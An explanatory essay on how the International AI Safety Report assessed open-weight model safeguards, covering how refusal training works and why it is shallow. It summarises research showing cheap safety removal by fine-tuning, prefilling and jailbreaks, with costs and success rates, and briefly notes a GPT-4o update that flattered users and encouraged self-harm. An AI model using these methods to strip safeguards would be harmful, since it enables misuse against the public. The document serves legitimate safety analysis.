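# Why the International AI Safety Report judged open-weight safeguards fragile

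## Open-weight models, their safeguards and the Report that assessed them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, keeps the weights private, and people can use the model only through an application or interface. Developers of both kinds of model add safeguards, technical measures meant to stop a model from helping people cause harm.

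The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how people can manage them. Independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write it for policymakers. They have judged that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove and that nobody can undo a release of weights. They weigh both points against the gains in research and access. In doing so, they consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

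### How a model comes to refuse a request

Current general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths of these connections are called weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. Programmers do not write the model's behaviour by hand. If a model declines to help with fraud, that is because training has set its weights so that a refusal is the likely output.

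Most commercial chatbots will decline to write an email that tricks a bank's customers into giving up their passwords. It takes at least two stages of training to make them refuse such requests.

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering. Its training data included letters from banks, marketing emails and news stories about scams, so it has the knowledge to write the fraudulent email and no specific safeguard to prevent it.

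The next step is refusal training. Developers give the model demonstrations of good answers, human raters score its outputs, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards the kind of output the raters scored highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. After enough examples of polite refusals to requests for help with fraud, the model declines the bank email too. Many developers add adversarial training, in which they write "jailbreaks" and train the model to handle them. These are prompts designed to get round the refusal, for instance by putting the request in cipher or splitting it into innocent-looking parts, and attackers keep finding new ones.

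Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to requests and leaves much of its underlying ability in place. A model that refuses to write a phishing email will still write a genuine notice to a bank's customers, which takes nearly the same skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

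Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. A company might fine-tune a model on radiological images to make it more useful to doctors, and refusal training is itself usually a form of fine-tuning. Someone who holds the weights can also use fine-tuning to undo refusal training. They can collect requests for help with fraud, pair each with a full and helpful answer, and train the model on those pairs. This changes the weights again, and the model then complies with such requests. This is an example of harmful fine-tuning, which is done to remove a model's safeguards or give it harmful abilities, and it costs a tiny fraction of what pre-training costs. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives such changes to the weights.

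### Degrees of access

Developers have more than two options when they release a model. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale with seven levels.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Whose computers run the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they cannot interact with the model | The developer's |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application or interface, such as a mobile chatbot | The developer's or its host's |
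| Access through an application programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | The developer's or its host's |
| API access to fine-tuning | Fine-tune the model for their own needs through the developer's service | The developer's or its host's |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model | The user's, or a cloud account the user controls |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download the training code and data as well, under a licence that limits use | The user's, or a cloud account the user controls |
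| Fully open | Download, use and modify everything without restrictions on use | The user's, or a cloud account the user controls |

Google's Flamingo is at the most closed level of access. The image generator Midjourney v7 offers hosted access, Claude 4 offers an API, and GPT-5 offers an API with fine-tuning. People often call these four levels "closed". Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are open-weight, while BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience project, also comes with its data and code, under a licence that restricts use.

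For safeguards, the important distinction is between fine-tuning a model through an API and downloading its weights. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-5 changes how the model behaves, but does so on a service that OpenAI controls, so OpenAI can inspect the training data, refuse the job or close the account. These controls are not complete protection, since several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite brought out harmful behaviour through such services. But once the weights are on someone else's machine, the developer can no longer intervene.

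"Open-weight" and "open source" differ in two respects, though they are often used as synonyms. Open source software usually comes with a licence that places minimal requirements on anyone who uses or changes it, and an open source model also includes the other essential components, such as source code, training data and documentation. Most publicly released models lack some of these components because their developers do not release the training code or data. Meta's Llama models also carry restrictive licence conditions, and they come with the code for running the model but not the code for training it. Experts disagree about which components a developer must publish for a model to count as open source, and whether any restriction on use is compatible with open source principles. Training data and code help researchers to understand and adapt a model, but harmful fine-tuning needs neither,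 so the evidence on safeguards applies to open-weight models whether or not they also count as open source.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around the model

Bengio and colleagues distinguish between AI models and systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access, content processing and other software. This distinction also explains why there are two kinds of safeguards. Some are trained into the model's weights, and others are part of the surrounding system.

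Three built-in safeguards matter most for open-weight models. The earliest is data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. A developer might leave out certain virology papers, or keep images of nudity out of an image generator's training data to prevent people from making fake intimate pictures with it. Filtering does little to prevent misuse like the bank email, because a model can learn most of what a fraudster needs from ordinary business correspondence. Filtering also has to happen before the most expensive stage of development. Casper and colleagues point out that a faulty filter may be discovered only at the end of a long training run, and the developer may then have to start again.

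Refusal training, described above, acts later and on behaviour. The third built-in safeguard, unlearning, is training meant to suppress particular knowledge or abilities that a model already has, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons. A developer can apply it to a finished model and aim it at a narrow subject, but it can damage related abilities, and it removes legitimate uses of the suppressed knowledge along with harmful ones. Filtering also aims for a model without a dangerous ability, but it keeps the material out of the training data, whereas unlearning tries to suppress what the model has already learned from it.

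External safeguards work while people are using the model. A well-defended commercial chatbot has several that apply to the request for a fraudulent bank email. An input filter scans the request before it reaches the model and may block it. If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse. If the model complies, an output filter can catch the draft before the user sees it. Other software may check the model's written reasoning for signs of a harmful plan. The company can also monitor accounts over time and end service to a customer who keeps asking for messages in the name of different banks. Some companies check who their customers are before granting access.

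Each of these safeguards has weaknesses. Filters use extra computing power, and some attacks defeat them. Account monitoring can miss a user who breaks a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, and strict enforcement can lock out researchers with good reasons for their questions. Developers therefore combine the safeguards, a strategy known as defence-in-depth, expecting one to catch what another misses. Bengio and colleagues still rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, so a model that runs without them loses an important protection.

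### What remains after a download

A person who downloads an open-weight model receives its weights, which are files of numbers, and usually some code for running them. They load the weights into a program that takes in text and prints the model's output. The program has an input filter only if someone adds one, so a user can leave it out. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues consider this very valuable because many users don't want to cause harm and will welcome the protection. But they also say that such tools are trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

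Developers also lose account monitoring, because prompts to a downloaded model never pass through their servers. They cannot see the request for the bank email or connect it with twenty others from the same person. This privacy is also one of the main attractions of open weights for law-abiding users, who can work with sensitive data without sending it to another company.

The developer also loses the ability to withdraw or repair the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year. Users were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model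 down, which deters many casual users, but people who already have copies can keep and share them.

A company that builds a product on an open-weight model can add its own filters and account checks, and its customers then face much the same obstacles as users of a closed model. But anyone with harmful intent can download the weights instead, which leaves only the safeguards built into the model. The central technical question about open-weight releases is therefore how well those safeguards hold up against someone who can alter the weights.

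### How the Report is produced

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The UK Government started the process and supplies operational support. The secretariat's staff come from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works. In his foreword to the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote that the UK Government had agreed that the scientists should have complete independence.

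More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations nominated the panel's members. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the January 2025 edition but is not on the 2026 list. Panel members give only technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the text, so no government or company can veto a finding.

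The industry reviewers included companies with opposing commercial interests in open weights, with Anthropic and OpenAI on one side and Meta and Hugging Face on the other. The list of reviewers does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, the Chinese developers whose open-weight models feature prominently in the 2026 edition.

The Report's writers synthesise published research and run no experiments for it. For the 2026 edition, they drew on evidence that appeared before December 2025. An asterisk in the reference list marks any paper that a for-profit AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. Few people specialise in open-weight safeguards, and some of them worked on both the Report and the research it assesses. Stephen Casper, the lead author of *Open Technical Problems*, belongs to the Report's writing group, and Bengio is among his co-authors, so agreement between the two documents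 is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams would be.

The Report describes options and the evidence for them, but it makes no specific policy recommendations and leaves the choice to governments. In the 2026 chapter on open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues do write that developers should not release such models without evaluating the risks, but they do not propose a law requiring such evaluations.

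The 2026 edition is narrower in scope than its predecessor. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves broader social questions to other bodies, including a separate United Nations scientific panel. Bengio co-chairs that panel, which released its preliminary findings on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

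Between full editions, the team publishes Key Updates, short supplements on particular developments. It introduced them in 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication, as it explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Transformer). The exact dates below come from two press releases: *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025) and *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026).

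- Interim report: May 2024
- First full Report: January 2025
- First Key Update: 15 October 2025
- Second Key Update: 25 November 2025
- Second full Report: 3 February 2026

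## What each edition of the Report concluded

Since January 2025, the Report has found that safeguards on open-weight models are comparatively easy to remove and that nobody can recall weights people have already downloaded. The February 2026 edition stated both findings a little more strongly. Over the same year, the Report became more cautious about using marginal risk to judge a release. It also began to treat data filtering, which looked promising, separately from built-in defences that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo.

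The interim report of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), has no chapter on open-weight models. In the foreword to the January 2025 edition, Bengio names them among the topics that contributors added later. The interim report does contain some of the reasoning behind the later judgment. It says that adversaries can typically find inputs that weaken a model's safeguards "with low to moderate effort", though this refers to jailbreaks, which also work on closed models. It also considered how much AI added to what people could already do, and found no clear evidence that current systems made it easier to obtain biological pathogens than the internet did. The January 2025 edition gave this kind of comparison a name, marginal risk.

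The October 2025 Key Update does not discuss open-weight models, but it describes a change that affects them. Bengio reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released their most advanced models with additional safeguards. OpenAI, for example, could not rule out that GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would help novices create biological weapons. Because the models were closed, the companies could rely partly on deployment controls and real-time monitoring, which an open-weight release would lack. Bengio listed both among the new protections in the November Update.

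The other three editions each have a section on open-weight models. Their main statements are as follows.

| Question | January 2025 | November 2025 Key Update | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easily can people remove safeguards? | "easier to remove for open models" | Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning | "much easier to remove for open-weight models" |
| Can anyone undo a release? | No "wholesale rollback of all existing copies" | Not discussed | Releases "are irreversible" |
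| Is marginal risk the right measure? | "high-level consensus" that it is | Not discussed | "One approach", but "complex in practice" |
| What are the benefits? | Research, innovation, access and outside scrutiny; effect on competition uncertain | Research, access, transparency and reproducibility | Research, innovation, access, outside scrutiny and control over sensitive data |
| How good are the technical defences? | "nascent", with "major trade-offs" | "immature", though data filtering is more robust | "fundamental limitations", though data filtering "shows promise" |

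The word "fragile" does not appear in these three sections or in the October Update. The closest term is "non-robust", which Bengio and colleagues use in February 2026 to describe current unlearning methods. "Fragile" reasonably summarizes what they say about refusal training and unlearning, but it fits their account of data filtering less well.

### Removing safeguards and recalling a release

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 notes that open-weight and closed models can both have safeguards that make them refuse harmful requests, and that these are easier to remove from open-weight models. The February 2026 edition repeats the point almost word for word, but says "much" easier. It also describes the methods more fully. An attacker can fine-tune the model for a harmful task, delete code meant to block harmful uses, or reverse the earlier safety training. Unlike the January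 2025 chapter, the 2026 edition adds that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, so the concern is with highly motivated attackers.

The January edition cites four works on circumventing safeguards and fine-tuning for harm to support this claim. The February edition cites nine, most of them from 2023 and 2024. They include a survey of harmful fine-tuning, an experiment on Meta's Llama 2, and a paper by Dmitrii Volkov on removing the safety fine-tuning from Llama 3, "in Minutes" according to its title. One of the nine concerns GPT-4, a closed model.

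In the February chapter, Bengio and colleagues write that bad actors can disable safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples. This understates the problem, because safeguards can also weaken when the training examples are harmless or the user means no harm, as the titles of the two papers they cite indicate. The papers are *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, by Qi and colleagues, and *Attack via Overfitting: 10-Shot Benign Fine-Tuning to Jailbreak LLMs*, by Xie, Song and Luo. The Qi paper is also among the nine and appears twice in the reference list under different numbers.

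The wording on recalling a release also became firmer. The January edition said that releasing a model with potential for malicious use was "generally not reversible". It illustrated the difficulty with Llama-3.1-405B, one of the most capable open-weight models of the time, which fits on a USB stick. The February edition omits both the example and the word "generally", and states in a heading that sharing model weights "is irreversible".

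The wording on hosting platforms also changed slightly. According to the January edition, removing a model from these sites puts a "sufficient barrier" in the way of many casual malicious users. The February edition changed this to a "significant barrier", which no longer implies that removal is enough to stop them. Its only reference for this point is the Hugging Face page of a single model, gpt-4chan. The Report cites no experiment to show that a release is irreversible, but one is hardly necessary, because people can copy and share the files.

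Both editions extend the argument to closed models whose weights are leaked or stolen. The January edition mentions reports that Llama 3.1 had leaked before its official release. The February edition covers the subject in a separate box, which says that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. It warns that stolen weights could carry similar risks to open ones, potentially without any of the mitigations that a developer prepares for a planned release.

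### Marginal risk, from "consensus" to "one approach"

The largest change in wording concerns marginal risk. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report described a "high-level consensus", formed since the interim report, that people should evaluate the risks of openness by comparing them with those of closed models or existing technology. It cited early studies of chatbots from 2023 that found no significant increase in biosecurity risk over existing technologies, but also several studies showing that openly released image generators such as Stable Diffusion had led to significantly more sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults.

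This consensus was about how to measure the risk, but the Report said in the same chapter that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. It urged policymakers to seek such evidence.

The February 2026 edition drops the word "consensus" from the discussion and describes assessing marginal risk as "one approach". Bengio and colleagues stress that it is hard to estimate how a system will affect overall risk after its release. They also warn that successive releases can together increase risk substantially, even if each one's marginal risk is acceptable.

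The January edition had already given that warning, calling it the "boiling frog" scenario. It said that companies or regulators must first set a tolerable level of risk, so that many small increases do not carry them past it unnoticed. But the warning appeared only in the body of the chapter, while the consensus appeared in the summary at the top. The February edition moved the warning into the summary.

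The baseline for comparing open releases also changed slightly, from "closed models or existing technology" in the January summary to "existing models or other technologies" in the February one. Existing models can include earlier open-weight releases. On that reading, each release raises the baseline for the next, which makes accumulating risk a more serious problem.

The February text does not reject marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues report no dispute over the idea and do not explain why they dropped the word "consensus". The four works they cite for the approach include a US government report on models with widely available weights and a Carnegie Endowment report whose subtitle refers to an "Emerging Consensus". They cite less support for the warning about accumulation: a workshop paper by Alaga and Chen, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, and a paper on pricing long-term AI uncertainty.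 They base the warning on an argument about how risks add up and offer no measurement of such an increase.

### Benefits, and a different gap in the evidence

All three editions recognise benefits of open weights. The January edition began with cost. By one estimate, the computing power used to train Google's Gemini cost $191 million, which few universities, companies or states could afford. Open weights let those that cannot afford it adapt an existing model, for example to serve a minority language or to write medical notes. They also let more people inspect the model and find its flaws.

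The January edition drew less certain conclusions about competition. It cited an estimate that a €1 billion investment in open source software in the European Union in 2018 produced an economic impact of €65–95 billion, and suggested that open-weight AI under an open source licence might have a similar effect. But it also described how a large company can gain from giving a model away. Its tools become the industry standard, outside developers improve them for free, and the company can recruit people who already know its technology. The chapter's "key evidence gap" was whether open weights increase or reduce market concentration.

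The chapter in the February 2026 Report no longer covers competition, and the key evidence gap it identifies is whether technical defences against misuse work in practice. The change partly reflects the second edition's narrower scope, since the January Report had a separate chapter on market concentration and the 2026 Report does not. The omission therefore does not mean researchers have settled the question of competition.

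The November Update had added another benefit: developers of closed models often adopt risk-mitigation practices from the open-weight community, and improvements in closed systems inform open research. The February Report adds privacy and comes closer than before to saying when openness is worthwhile. It says that for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the additional risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. It offers no such judgement for more capable models.

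### Technical defences, from "nascent" to "fundamental limitations"

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 described two kinds of defence for open weights. One was to divide a model so that the developer could publish its safe capabilities and hold back the dangerous ones. The other was to make the model's performance collapse when someone tampers with the weights. The Report called methods for the second "nascent" and said that they made models less efficient, less stable and worse at harmless tasks.

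The Report was also pessimistic about data filtering. It listed "limited training data sets" and content filters as built-in safeguards that a person with the weights could circumvent.

By November the Report had separated data filtering from other safeguards, citing recent evidence which suggested that filtering dangerous topics out of the pre-training data was more robust. Bengio reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse unlearning, and that skilled people could often undo attempts to delete concepts such as violence from a model's internal workings. Overall, the Report still concluded that defences for open-weight models "remain immature".

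The February edition contains a stronger statement in favour of filtering. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent adversarial fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. They also give several reasons for caution:

- Filters make mistakes, and applying them to very large datasets is expensive.
- Whether a text is harmful depends on its context, and training data comes in many languages.
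- Filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.
- It may also remove abilities that people want.

In both editions, the claim that filtering makes open-weight models harder to tamper with depends on very little research. The November edition cites one study, *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). The February edition makes the claim several times and cites a single study each time.

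The same edition includes the most pessimistic sentence in the series, that there are "fundamental limitations to how thoroughly open-weight models can be safeguarded". This goes further than calling the methods "immature", because a fundamental limitation may remain even after more work improves them. The sentence is still compatible with the praise for filtering. Bengio and colleagues say only that filtering makes a model more resistant to tampering, and someone with the weights can still train the model further.

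The February edition also reports that developers have begun to use these defences in real releases. It gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's own documentation, versions fine-tuned for harm did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. The edition adds that researchers still find it hard to test such safeguards reliably, so their effectiveness against real attackers remains uncertain.

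### Report writers among the authors of the evidence

Several contributors wrote studies that the Report cites. How much this matters depends on the conclusion in question.

The overlap between the Report's writers and the researchers they cite matters little for the finding that people can easily remove safeguards. Of the nine works that Bengio and colleagues cite for it in February 2026, only *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), by Che, Casper and colleagues, has an author on the Report's writing team. Without that paper, the finding would still have eight others behind it.

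The statement about "fundamental limitations" is much less independent. The writers support it with three works, and each has at least one author who also worked on the 2026 Report:

- Casper and colleagues' survey of open problems, whose authors include the Report's chair.
- *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), led by Elizabeth Seger, a member of the 2026 writing group.
- *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023), co-written by Ben Bucknall, one of the Report's three chapter leads.

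These citations show that the writers have held the view for some time, but not that outsiders reached it independently. The evidence for data filtering has a similar weakness, because Casper is the second author of *Deep Ignorance* and was in the writing group for the November Update, which cites the paper.

The overlap extends beyond researchers who emphasise risk. Sayash Kapoor, who has argued for judging open models by their marginal risk, belonged to the writing groups for both full editions. He and Rishi Bommasani, another member of those groups, co-wrote, with others, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2024). The February edition cites that article for the claim that open weights drive innovation and adapts its scale of access levels from it. Kapoor did not work on the November Update, which does not discuss marginal risk, but the Update's focus on technical safeguards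 is enough to explain the omission.

It is hard to argue that one camp controlled the chapter, because some contributors do not clearly belong to either side. Bommasani also co-wrote Casper's survey, and Seger contributed to the Carnegie report that the writers cite in support of marginal risk. The field has few specialists, so a panel that excluded everyone who had published on the subject would have lacked expertise.

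Still, shared authorship makes the number of citations less informative. When the writers cite their own earlier judgement, as they largely do on "fundamental limitations", the extra references add little support. Other teams can repeat an experiment, whoever ran it first, so the case for the Report's conclusions depends more on the experiments than on how many of its sources agree.

### A recommendation in a neutral report

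The interim report makes no comment on which policy options are appropriate, and both full editions disclaim specific policy recommendations. Yet in the February chapter, Bengio and colleagues write that developers who publish their weights and want to avoid catastrophic harm "should not release models without evaluating risks". They want these developers to run the established tests for closed models and additional ones, because bad actors can fine-tune an open model to remove its protections.

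This is a recommendation in the ordinary sense, and the January chapter has no equivalent. That chapter concluded that decisions about regulating open-weight models had "no single correct answer" and that governments would reach different conclusions depending on their priorities.

The sentence is consistent with the letter of the disclaimer. It addresses developers rather than governments and does not specify which tests they should run or what result should prevent a release. Its advice is also conditional on developers wanting to avoid catastrophic harm.

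Near the beginning of the chapter, Bengio and colleagues ask whether some open-weight models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing, or receive special exemptions, for instance from reporting rules. They do not answer the question, but they later say that developers should test open models in additional ways, which favours the stricter option, at least as a matter of good practice.

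The Report cites no study for the recommendation, which follows from its two main findings. If others can remove a model's safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw the model, testing for dangerous abilities has to happen before release and include versions with the safeguards removed. The harder policy questions are how much testing is enough, who should check it and which results should stop a release. The Report takes no position on these. It acknowledges that such evaluations may be difficult in practice because new capabilities can be unpredictable. The measures it describes include giving auditors full access before release and releasing a model in stages to progressively larger groups.

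## Experiments that retrain released models for harmful use

The Report's advice to test open-weight models with their safeguards removed assumes that attackers can easily remove those safeguards. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers fine-tune a model that refuses harmful requests and count how often it still refuses. These experiments measure how often a model complies, but they don't test whether fine-tuning can also add dangerous abilities that the model didn't learn earlier in training. OpenAI tested this on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025, and its researchers wrote that they had little earlier work to draw on.

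### Why refusal training comes off cheaply

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker can reverse it without teaching the model any chemistry. A small number of examples can be enough to change how the model responds to harmful requests.

Experiments that add refusals also suggest that a little training can change whether a model refuses. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Meta's early LLaMA model to follow instructions, and included a few hundred demonstrations of safe behaviour, about 3% of the training examples. The models became substantially safer and did about as well as before on standard tests of ability. With too many safety examples, they began to refuse harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. This doesn't prove that refusals are also easy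 to remove, but they would be easy to add and remove if refusal is a thin layer over a much larger body of knowledge.

Retraining also takes little computing power. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and the training software has to store running averages for each one, which takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Companies and researchers use it every day for legitimate purposes.

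The saving comes from training far fewer numbers. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. Low-rank adaptation adds a correction to W, which is the product of two smaller matrices, B and A. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, their product is the same size as W. But training adjusts only the 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers in B and A, about 0.4% of the number in W. The 8 is the "rank" of the correction. A low rank means that the correction can change W in only a few independent ways, which is enough for many purposes. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula for the count of trained numbers, the rank multiplied by the sum of rows and columns, and uses the same width and rank as its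 examples.

For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reported that the method could cut the number of trained values by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. Memory falls by less because the computer still has to hold the original model. In their tests, the resulting models matched or outperformed fully fine-tuned ones. The correction is a small separate file that people can share and attach to their own copies of the model.

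### Refusals that are only a few words deep

The low cost of fine-tuning does not fully explain why so few examples are enough. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that a few are enough because refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of a model's answer.

The researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to two small chat models. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a version of Google's Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The base versions of these models, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions for Llama and 85.4% for Gemma. When the researchers made every answer from the base models start with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%. Base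 models are trained on text that contains many refusals and will usually finish one that has begun, so training that supplies only the opening words can make a model look safe.

A second test compared the chat models with their base versions token by token. At each point in an answer, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The researchers took a set of harmful answers and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the two models' probabilities differed at each position. This measure adds up P × log(P/Q) over all possible tokens, where P is the probability from one model and Q the probability from the other. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. As the researchers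 supplied more of the opening themselves, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

Qi and colleagues trace this to how developers train refusals. People who write example answers for training have no reason to write one that starts to explain how to commit a burglary and then switches to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, raters score only what the model produces, and a model that always opens with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening for them to mark down. The training therefore has little effect on the later parts of an answer.

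This also helps explain why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the model's errors and the resulting adjustments were both largest on the opening tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The paper also tested two remedies. Training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals made models more resistant to several kinds of jailbreak. A modified form of fine-tuning, which limits how much the opening tokens can change, preserved more of the model's refusals. This method could help a company that runs a fine-tuning service and controls the training, but someone with their own copy of the weights can still use ordinary fine-tuning.

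*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity separates harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal was clear only when the researchers inserted a marker that normally opens the model's turn in a conversation. A model's internal activity can therefore indicate that an answer is harmful while the model continues to write it. Developers could use this signal to interrupt a harmful answer, but only if the person running the model leaves the check in place.

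*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that makes refusals deeper. Averaged over three models, the method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th token 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. The trained models also held up better when someone supplied the opening of a harmful answer. Whether deeper refusals would help much against retraining is less clear, because retraining can change a model's probabilities at any point in an answer. They might force an attacker to train for longer.

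### The first experiments, in 2023 and 2024

The Report cites *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model, Llama-2-7b-Chat, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service. The researchers gave each model 330 requests from 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The percentages below are the shares of answers that received a 5 before and after fine-tuning.

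| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | Not tested | 0% to 18.8% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The researchers say developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make such models safe. The fine-tuned models also complied with kinds of request that the training data did not contain.

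The last three rows cover fine-tuning by people who mean no harm. Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct are popular datasets that developers use to make models more helpful, and fine-tuning on any of them weakened a model's safeguards. The effect was much smaller than with harmful examples, and Llama 2 still avoided the worst rating on more than 80% of requests. But a company might never notice the change. The researchers give the example of a chatbot for high school students whose makers trust the original model's safety training and don't retest the model after fine-tuning.

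They suggest two possible causes. The model may forget some of its refusal training as it learns something new, or training it to be more helpful may work directly against training it to refuse. Safeguards weakened more on some subjects than others, and those covering malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weakest. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025), another of the Report's sources, compared harmless datasets from several fields and found that features such as the prompts' length, sentiment and variety of vocabulary influenced how much a model's safeguards weakened.

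Qi and colleagues' 2023 results came from a small version of Llama 2. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that the largest version, then the most capable open-weight model, was no harder to change. The researchers spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip on which most AI models run. On a test they had written, the original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the modified version refused five. On a second test, the modified version refused five of 520.

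Removing the refusals did not appear to reduce the model's general ability. The modified model scored 0.63 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 0.62 for the original, and 0.83 instead of 0.82 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. These differences are too small to mean much. The modified model also complied with most requests for help with breaching copyright, which the researchers' training data had not covered. The researchers kept the weights, the training data and the exact method private to avoid helping others repeat the work.

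Volkov (2024) estimated in *Badllama 3* that better algorithms had cut the GPU time needed to strip a model's safety training from hundreds of hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024.

### Whether newer models hold up better

Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are now several generations old, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that many later models share their weakness.

Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Attack via Overfitting*, found that fine-tuning on only ten harmless question-and-answer pairs could remove the refusals of ten different language models. In the earlier experiments with Alpaca and Dolly, harmless data had done only limited damage, and by accident. The new result also weakens the case for inspecting training data, which may contain nothing objectionable.

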